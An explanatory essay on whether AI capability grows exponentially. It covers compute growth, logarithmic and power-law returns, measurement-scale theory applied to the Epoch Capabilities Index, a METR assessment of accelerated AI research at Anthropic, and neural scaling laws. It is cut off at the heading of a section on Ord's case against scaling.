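# Exponential inputs, logarithmic returns, and whether AI capability grows exponentially

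## What grows exponentially and what grows with the logarithm of compute

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until the model does well on a very large body of examples. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, and models have improved on almost every test that researchers give them. On many tests, scores rise by roughly equal steps each time developers multiply the computing power by the same factor, so the scores climb in a straight line over the years while computing power grows exponentially. Many people nevertheless infer from the growth in computing power and the improving scores that AI capability grows exponentially, and a common argument about the misuse of AI rests on that claim.

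### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows *exponentially* if it multiplies by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time is constant. It grows *linearly* if it gains the same amount in each period. Neither term implies a speed, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Savings at 1 per cent compound interest grow exponentially, and the distance covered by an express train at constant speed grows linearly.

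Returns are *logarithmic* if multiplying the input by a constant factor always adds the same amount to the output. They follow a *power law* if multiplying the input by a constant factor always multiplies the output by another constant factor. The table shows both kinds of returns for a hypothetical technology whose input grows tenfold a year.

| Year | Input | Output with logarithmic returns | Output with power-law returns |
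|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 50 | 16 |

With logarithmic returns, the output gains 10 every year, which is linear growth. With power-law returns, it doubles every year, which is exponential growth, but slower than the input's. After four years, the output has grown by a factor of 16 and the input by a factor of 10,000. So when an input grows exponentially, the output may or may not do the same.

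### How fast compute grows

The most important input here is computing power, or *compute*, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations. *Training compute* is the number of operations used to build a model, and *inference compute* is the number the finished model uses to work on a task. Inference compute used to be a minor factor, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps require more operations and bring large gains on hard problems in mathematics and programming.

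Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development, publishes the standard figures for training compute. According to the November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI*, compute for the largest language models grows fivefold a year (90 per cent confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months, and has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a slowdown at the frontier around 2018 whose date and size depend on how one fits the curve. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025.

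The data on inference covers a shorter period. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated how much work the world's AI chips could do running agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

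Counting raw operations leaves out much of the growth, because better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. The number needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program of 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. *Effective compute* adjusts for this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. The algorithmic factor is the least certain. Bengio and colleagues report a range of two to six for it, so the total could be anywhere from 7.5 to 22.5 times a year. Effective compute grows exponentially at any of these rates.

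### From an exponential input to a linear score

Suppose that a test score *S* has logarithmic returns to an input *X*:

$$S = a + b \log X$$

Here *b* is the number of points that each multiplication of the input buys (each tenfold, if the logarithm is to base 10). Suppose also that the input starts at *X*₀ and multiplies by *g* every year, so that after *t* years it stands at *X*₀*g*ᵗ. Putting the second expression into the first gives

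$$S = (a + b \log X_0) + (b \log g)\,t$$

The part in the first brackets is constant, so the score rises by the same amount, *b* log *g* points, every year. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on some test, and compute grows fivefold a year, the test score rises by about 7 points a year, since the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7. People on both sides of the dispute can accept this identity.

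The line's slope depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, so it changes much less than the factor does. Tripling the growth of effective compute from 7.5 to 22.5 times a year would steepen the line by only about half. A slowdown would also have a muted effect. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year. If spending stopped growing and training compute rose at that rate alone, scores would, other things equal, climb at about a quarter of their present speed. They would not level off until compute stopped growing exponentially or scores reached the test's maximum.

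Under a power law with an exponent between 0 and 1, exponential growth in the input produces slower exponential growth in the output. If *X* grows by a factor of *g* each year and the output is proportional to *X* raised to a power *p*, the output grows by a factor of *g* to the power *p* each year. With *p* at 0.3 and compute growing fivefold a year, the output grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, doubling about every 17 months.

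Epoch AI's data fit the logarithmic case. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single estimate of its capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, while training compute grew exponentially. For models without reasoning, the rise was only 6 points a year. Faster growth in training compute cannot explain the difference, because Epoch AI reports a steady growth rate since 2020. Either a tenfold increase in compute now yields more points than it did, or another input, such as inference compute, has started to contribute. The identity holds while *b* and *g* are constant, but at least *b* can change.

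The choice of output number matters just as much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. On their original scale the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, in a straight line, although their method used no information about dates or compute. They then compared their scores with the *time horizon*, the time that people need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, and found that an exponential formula links the two:

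$$\text{time horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

where *C* is a model's capability score. A yearly gain of 0.55 in *C* multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, which means a doubling every four to five months. So a capability that rises linearly on one scale doubles several times a year on the other. The invented table contains the same relation: the power-law column is 2 raised to a power that goes up by one whenever the logarithmic column goes up by 10.

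### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Charts add to the confusion. Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal differences, but on a logarithmic axis they represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000.

If the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows years, a straight line means exponential growth. Training compute follows such a line, which makes its growth look less dramatic than it is. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic and it shows compute, a straight line means logarithmic returns, since each further step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the last and gives the same gain. This kind of chart makes the technology look better than it is, as Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). On ordinary axes, the logarithmic column of the table reaches 40 within the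 first tenth of the chart's width and needs the other nine tenths to get from 40 to 50. A power law gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

Training compute grows about fivefold each year, so a plot of scores against release dates has, in practice, a logarithmic compute axis, even though neither axis is drawn on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that plot means that scores are rising steadily over time, and that each year's gain required about five times as much compute as the previous year's.

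### The disputed claim

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper in ecological economics, is a clear example of the exponential claim. It opens by stating that AI "is advancing exponentially". Its main evidence is data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the length of the tasks models complete with 80 per cent success has doubled about every seven months. From this the paper concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year", will be over 1,000 times as capable as today within six years, and will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by 2030.

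The arithmetic is right. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and about 1,250 over six years. But O'Neill and colleagues go from "three times as long a task" to "three times as capable" without argument, and that step needs defending. They do add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. That is a reasonable caution about how far the data reach, but it doesn't explain what "5,000 times more capable" means. In discussing exponentially growing capabilities, they also cite the growth of training compute, which is an input.

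In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of what goes into training and running it. His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His third is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows faster than any exponential.

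These statements are consistent, because they concern different quantities. If intelligence is the natural logarithm of resources, and value were merely exponential in intelligence, then value would equal resources raised to some power:

$$V = e^{k \ln R} = R^{k}$$

With *k* above 1, value would grow faster than spending, and super-exponential value would eventually exceed any power of spending. Someone who accepts all this can conclude, as Altman does, that intelligence rises slowly and linearly while investors still have every reason to multiply their spending. His evidence for the three observations is uneven. He supports the fall in cost with the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies bill, which fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He offers no unit for intelligence or its value, and his company depends on the investment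 that he uses the third observation to justify.

Other researchers accept task length as the measure but dispute the shape of its curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and placed its turning point, after which growth slows, in June 2025. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and the curve's shape is hard to determine from so few models. No general plateau has followed. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that its index was rising by 14 points a year. Genewein and colleagues write that exponentially growing effective compute may bring "linear or exponential growth in frontier AI capabilities, or anything in-between". More data on the same curves would not fully settle the question, because the answer depends partly on how capability is measured.

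The choice of number matters for safety because of what may be called the outpacing argument. According to this argument, AI-enabled attacks grow exponentially more powerful while people develop and deploy defences more slowly, so the attacks pull ahead and the risk of serious harm rises.

Altman's first two observations show why it is hard to judge whether AI capability grows exponentially. A model's intelligence may rise only with the logarithm of resources, yet an attacker with a fixed budget could run ten times as many copies of a given model next year and a hundred times as many the year after. It is therefore unclear whether "capability grows exponentially" has a definite meaning, and which quantity would have to grow exponentially for defences to fall behind.

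## When a measure can show exponential growth

To grow exponentially, a quantity must multiply by the same factor in each period, so the claim makes sense only if multiples of the quantity are meaningful. For many familiar measures, they are not. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit the same change is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36 per cent. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the general rule in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by the changes one can make to all their numbers without losing information.

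### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An *ordinal* scale records only order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond), but any other ten increasing numbers would work as well. An *interval* scale also records the size of differences, so one can only multiply every number by a positive constant and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a *ratio* scale, zero means none of the quantity is present, so one can only multiply, as when converting metres to feet.

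A claim is about the quantity itself only if it stays true under every permitted change. Otherwise, it depends on the numbers chosen to represent the quantity. The table applies several changes to a measure with values of 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years.

| Change to the numbers | Readings | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 40, 80 | Doubles every year |
| Multiply by 3 | 30, 60, 120, 240 | Doubles every year |
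| Add 100 | 110, 120, 140, 180 | Grows by 9, 17 and 29 per cent; the gains double |
| Take logarithms (base 10) | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 | Equal steps |
| Renumber freely, keeping the order | 1, 50, 60, 61 | Slows almost to a halt |

Only multiplication preserves the doubling among these changes, so a constant doubling time requires a ratio scale. Adding 100 breaks the doubling, but each gain is still twice the previous one, so an interval scale is enough to claim that progress is speeding up or is now twice as fast as before. Ordinal data support neither of these two claims, because every row of the table represents such data equally well.

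Taking logarithms of capability scores is permitted only on an ordinal scale, which ranks models without measuring the distances between them. Whether progress is linear or exponential has an answer if capability has an interval scale, where equal steps differ from growing ones, but not if researchers can only rank models.

A ranking can show which of two laboratories covered the same stretch of progress faster. Suppose one laboratory took two years to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another took one year. The second laboratory was faster over that stretch whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, because the comparison is between two lengths of time. A ranking cannot show whether a laboratory covered one stretch faster than a later one. Claims that AI progress has accelerated nearly always compare different stretches, since this year's best models are better than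 those of any earlier year.

### Test scores and contest ratings

A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, and counts have a ratio scale, so 40 correct answers are twice as many as 20. But people use the score as a sign of something else, such as skill at mathematics, and twice the score doesn't mean twice the skill. A model that moves from 98 to 99 per cent has raised its score by about 1 per cent and halved its errors, but neither figure measures how much its skill improved. A score of zero also rarely means no ability, and a score of 60 per cent cannot double because the maximum is 100.

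Contests yield better-behaved numbers. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a positive strength *s*, and the probability that player A beats player B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The odds of A winning are then *s*ᴬ to *s*ᴮ. Multiplying every strength by the same constant leaves all the predictions as they were, while adding a constant alters them, so strength has a ratio scale. Its zero belongs to a player who always loses. The Elo ratings of chess express the same information in logarithms:

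$$R = 400 \log_{10} s + \text{constant}$$

Only differences in Elo matter. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

A player who gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly in Elo, while the player's Bradley–Terry strength grows by a factor of 1.78 a year. Both descriptions are correct, and the exponential one means that the player's odds of beating any given opponent double about every 14 months. It describes only the odds of winning. A model that outscores another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times as good at programming, since it may be slightly better and very consistent.

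### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index (the ECI) rests on nearly the same mathematics, with benchmarks in place of opponents. The method is *item response theory*, which educational testers developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula for the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

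$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope *α* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

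Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. Ho and colleagues explain that more than one set of numbers fits those scores equally well. The formula predicts the same scores if one adds the same constant to every capability and difficulty, or if one multiplies them all by a positive factor and divides the slopes by that factor. These are the two changes that define an interval scale. To settle on one set of numbers, Epoch AI assigns 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, much as Celsius assigned numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water.

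Ratios of ECI values therefore mean nothing. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a ratio of about 1.46. On the ECI scale, they score 150 and 130, a ratio of only 1.15. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves.

Ratios of differences between scores are the same whichever pair of anchors the index uses. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. Fable's 24-point lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index's trend of 14 points a year is 0.7 times that 20-point lead.

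All of this depends on the S-shaped logistic curve in the formula. Turned round, the formula reads

$$\alpha_b (C_m - D_b) = \ln \frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

On any one benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent then counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88, or from 88 to 95. This equivalence comes from the choice of curve rather than from the scores. Ho and colleagues chose the curve for its simplicity, expecting scores to rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a benchmark's range and to flatten at the ends.

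There is a further choice in the formula, which bears directly on exponential growth. It compares capability and difficulty by subtraction. Suppose instead that one writes *c* for *e* raised to the power *C*, and *d* for *e* raised to the power *D*. The formula becomes

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + (d_b / c_m)^{\alpha_b}}$$

The exponential version of the ECI compares a model's capability with a benchmark's difficulty by division, as the Bradley–Terry model does, and predicts the same score as the ECI for every model on every benchmark. *C* rises by 14 points a year, while *c* multiplies by a constant factor each year. No benchmark result can favour one version over the other, so neither the ECI's straight line nor the exponential version's curve is evidence about whether capability grows exponentially.

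The exponential version also lacks a definite doubling time, because the size of a point is arbitrary. One could try to define a point by its effect on the odds, meaning the ratio of marks won to marks missed, but that effect varies because benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by 3 on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and by 19 on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21. A model's odds would double in the same number of months on every benchmark only if all the slopes were equal.

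### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The most discussed recent measurement of AI progress is of its speed. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon data, examined internal records at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. An earlier figure of 1.7, from the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, left out unreleased models that METR could include.

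Overall, METR is less certain than the confidence interval implies. It estimates an acceleration of about twofold, for well-specified tasks only, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. METR proposes AI's own work on AI research as the main cause. It attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to this work, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

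"1.9 times as fast" may sound like a claim that needs a ratio scale, but it compares two rates of gain. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be the index values at the start, middle and end of two periods of equal length. If one multiplies every value by *a* and adds *k*, the comparison comes out the same:

$$\frac{(a y_3 + k) - (a y_2 + k)}{(a y_2 + k) - (a y_1 + k)} = \frac{y_3 - y_2}{y_2 - y_1}$$

An interval scale is therefore enough to show acceleration, but a weaker scale is not. Dividing every distance on the AECI above the October 2025 level by 1.9 keeps all models in the same order but removes the acceleration. METR also describes its finding as roughly two years of historical progress in one year, which requires an interval scale too. No earlier models were as good as this year's, so there is no record of how long such gains used to take, and the "two years" figure comes from extending the old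 trend line upwards.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty in estimating the two slopes, assuming the index is sound. It doesn't account for the possibility that a point at the top of the index represents a different amount of capability than a point lower down. METR raises the related concern that the index favors tasks whose results are easy to verify and may overstate general improvement. Another concern is that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

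Even on a fixed scale, the shape of the change can be disputed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, redraws METR's graph and finds that the points also fit a sudden jump when Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's version still includes an acceleration, but a smaller one. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump may not happen again next year.

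Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public statement of when it will take further safety measures, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" that depends on this kind of number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when overall progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold has no definite location without an interval scale for "overall capabilities progress", so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on that scale.

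### The case against any scale of general capability

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no such scale exists and that AI capability has "no good y-axis". He starts from the requirement above that claims about the size or speed of progress need an interval scale and claims about multiples need a ratio scale. He then observes that every number for AI capability depends on two links. The first is between the measurement and the thing measured, such as a score on a mathematics test and the propensity to answer such questions correctly. The second is between the thing measured and what people care about, which in this example is being good at mathematics.

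A measure can rank people correctly even when the links are loose. Someone who scores higher on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics, as long as the test has something to do with the subject. But a measure can show how far apart people are only if both links come close to a law of nature. Running speed meets this condition because a person's time over 100 metres is nearly the same thing as how fast they are. Footballing ability doesn't meet it, even though a scout can time sprints to a hundredth of a second and better players are on the whole a little faster. The percentage by which Zinedine Zidane outran an ordinary professional was not the percentage by which he was better at football.

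Lewis finds that each of the usual measures fails at one of the two links. Benchmark scores fail at the link to real ability. Elo ratings work for games, where being good and winning are nearly the same, but the fit is imperfect even there. The best chess engines never lose to humans, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The ECI resembles IQ because its intervals come from its makers' assumptions. A rise in IQ from 85 to 100 equals a rise from 130 to 145 because the test designers defined the numbers that way.

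Replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable curve would change the details but not the broad picture. Lewis notes that even replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a very similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. The assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching, matters far more. Without it, one could stretch or compress any part of the capability scale and adjust each benchmark's curve to fit the same scores, so the scores would determine only the order of the models.

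One could try to strengthen the scale by choosing only benchmarks with the same slope. Its numbers would then have a clear meaning, the log-odds of a correct answer. In Lewis's view, the scale would be a valid measure of the wrong thing, since answering the questions still isn't the ability they are supposed to test.

Researchers write benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change as the models do. From 2024 on, as the first reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the tasks at which reasoning models are strongest. An index that combines all benchmarks into a single score will then give more weight to those strengths, and the newest models will rise faster on it than they would have with the old mix of benchmarks.

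Errors in the estimated slopes can produce the same effect. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 0.2, but the statistical procedure, which pulls unusual slopes towards the average, estimates it at 0.15. A model that improves from 20 to 80 per cent on that benchmark has gained 14 points, but the index will show a gain of 18 unless other benchmarks correct it. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and that the gap is wider without the pull towards the average. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, but it does show that the tests could account for part of the 2024 kink.

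His argument applies an older one. Joel Michell, in *Measurement in Psychology* (1999), objected that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental abilities without testing whether the abilities are quantities. An attribute can have a order from less to more without the differences between its levels having sizes. According to Michell, the claim that an ability is a quantity is an empirical hypothesis that might be false, and a statistical model that assumes it cannot confirm it.

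The hypothesis is testable in principle. In 1964 the mathematicians R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that ordinal data alone can establish an interval scale if they meet certain consistency conditions. For AI, the simplest condition is that if one model beats another on one benchmark, it never loses to it on a different one. AI models meet this condition only roughly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted. They also found that on a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. So even the ranking of models is approximate, and the sizes of the gaps between them are even less certain.

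### Epoch AI's defence and the lesson of thermometers

Epoch AI makes a stronger claim for its index than Lewis would allow. Its *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, but notes that other quantities, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. That last point is right, but the formula doesn't justify the word "impressive". It ensures only that equal numbers of points have equal effects on the log-odds of a given benchmark.

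The better defence is empirical. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each curve predicted the results of models released later. Every curve has an adjustable constant and multiplier, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the index's zero point or the size of its units.

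Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the exact rate of growth remains unknown. Frequent releases can make progress look faster, but the acceleration remained when the researchers filled in daily values between releases.

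WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI attributes this to WeirdML giving a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also warns that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. Lewis instead suspects that the other three measures are distorted because they all moved on to harder, steeper tests at about the same time. WeirdML is one benchmark with a shallow slope, so it should be free of that distortion.

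Both explanations fit the four results. Agreement among three measures doesn't rule out Lewis's, because the three may share a flaw. Epoch AI concedes that the measures showing acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and training is therefore easiest. On either account, the acceleration is best established for that kind of task.

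Early students of heat faced a similar problem. Mercury, alcohol and air expand in different ways, so thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. Nobody could check which was right without a thermometer that people already trusted. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they solved this. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with one another, reasoning that thermometers of a good type should at least give matching readings. Air thermometers agreed most closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used thermodynamics to define a temperature that depends on no particular substance and has an absolute zero. Temperature had begun as a ranking of hotter and colder, and with an absolute zero it could be measured on a ratio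 scale.

This history shows that a scale can be useful before the theory behind it is finished. It also suggests building capability indices from different sets of benchmarks and checking whether they agree about the distances between models. Epoch AI's comparison of four measures is one such test, and in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the organisation announced plans to let users build the index from benchmarks they choose. So far the agreement is partial. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd wrote that he could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. He guessed that Anthropic's contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while scores at the top of Epoch AI's depend mainly on mathematics.

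Lewis mentions Chang's book, but he hopes, rather than expects, that AI measurement will develop as thermometry did. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave slightly different temperatures, whereas the ECI and the time horizon produce curves of different shapes, one straight and the other exponential. Thermometers could be calibrated against the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI research has few such fixed points. Benchmark writers also change their tests in response to better models, while the boiling point of water stayed the same as thermometers improved.

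### Measures for a stated purpose

Another reply is to give up on measuring general capability and choose a measure that suits the question at hand. *General capability* itself ends close to this position, with Lewis suggesting that incidents, insurance premiums and newly listed software vulnerabilities are better evidence of whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk than any overall score. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the same forum, recommends tracking particular milestones, or data on how much people use AI and how it affects the economy, even though such data arrive later and are harder to collect.

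Many of these quantities, such as incidents, money and hours, already have ratio scales, so doubling has a definite meaning. A claim that one of them doubles every year can be true or false without a theory of intelligence. The choice of measure also changes what counts as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that a moderate rise in the ECI recently brought a large increase in the quality-adjusted amount of AI research labour. That labour is the relevant measure of whether AI will speed up its own development, and ECI points matter only for predicting it.

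A ratio scale doesn't help if it measures the wrong quantity. Lewis gives the example of defining musicianship as the speed at which someone can play the notes. It is clear what doubling that speed means, but the definition is useless. Human working time also has a ratio scale, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold. Anyone who reports a doubling in such a quantity therefore has to show separately that the quantity governs the outcome in question.

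## How far returns to compute are logarithmic

Returns to compute are logarithmic if test scores rise linearly while compute grows exponentially. Much of the research on these returns measures how well a model predicts text, which improves as a power law. Accuracy on a single exam follows an S-shaped curve. All three patterns look alike on a chart over a modest range of compute, and people often treat them as the same.

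### Loss, accuracy and logarithmic scores

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and researchers judge it by the *loss*:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it, and *n* is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100 per cent would have a loss of 0.

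The loss falls as a power law in compute *C*, down to a floor *E* that exists because nobody can predict text perfectly:

$$L = E + K C^{-p}$$

Accuracy on an exam cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so it roughly follows an S-curve, where *C*₅₀ is the compute at which the model gets half the questions right:

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + (C_{50}/C)^{k}}$$

A strictly logarithmic score, *S* = *a* + *b* log *C*, has neither a floor nor a ceiling.

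The table gives an invented example of each. The loss has an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, and the odds of a correct answer triple with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss (power law) | Accuracy (S-curve) | Score (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4% | 10 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 10% | 20 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 25% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 50% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 75% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 90% | 60 |
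| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 96% | 70 |

The accuracy column rises by 25 points per tenfold increase in the middle and by only 6 at either end. Someone who saw only the middle rows would call the returns logarithmic. The loss column also looks nearly straight, but its steps shrink from 0.33 to 0.18. A power law with a small exponent resembles a logarithm because

$$C^{-p} = e^{-p \ln C} \approx 1 - p \ln C$$

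whenever *p* ln *C* is small.

Real exam results show the flat start and the straight middle. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations did no better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. With four options per question, guessing scores 25 per cent, so accuracy could keep rising at that rate for at most a two-million-fold increase in compute before it reached 100 per cent.

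### What the scaling laws found

The best-known power law comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Their formula has no floor, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. To halve it, compute must grow from *C*₁ to *C*₂ such that

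$$\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)^{-0.05} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

Even if training compute grows fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes almost nine years.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) revised this law. The earlier paper had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable numbers) and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better.

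They also added a floor. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text, their formula is

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Training takes about 6*ND* operations. If a developer splits a compute budget optimally between *N* and *D*, both fractions shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Halving the part of the loss above the floor then takes about 90 times the compute (2 to the power 6.5). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same data and got different constants, which lower the figure to about 50.

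The two formulas describe similar curves over the range of compute that the 2020 paper covered, even though one gives an answer of 90 and the other one million. They differ mainly in where they put zero. Halving a loss, like halving a temperature, has a definite meaning only if zero is well defined. Chinchilla's predicted loss was about 1.94, of which only 0.25 lies above the newer formula's floor. On that formula, a 90-fold increase in compute would halve the 0.25, but no amount of compute could halve the total.

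### Ord's case against scaling

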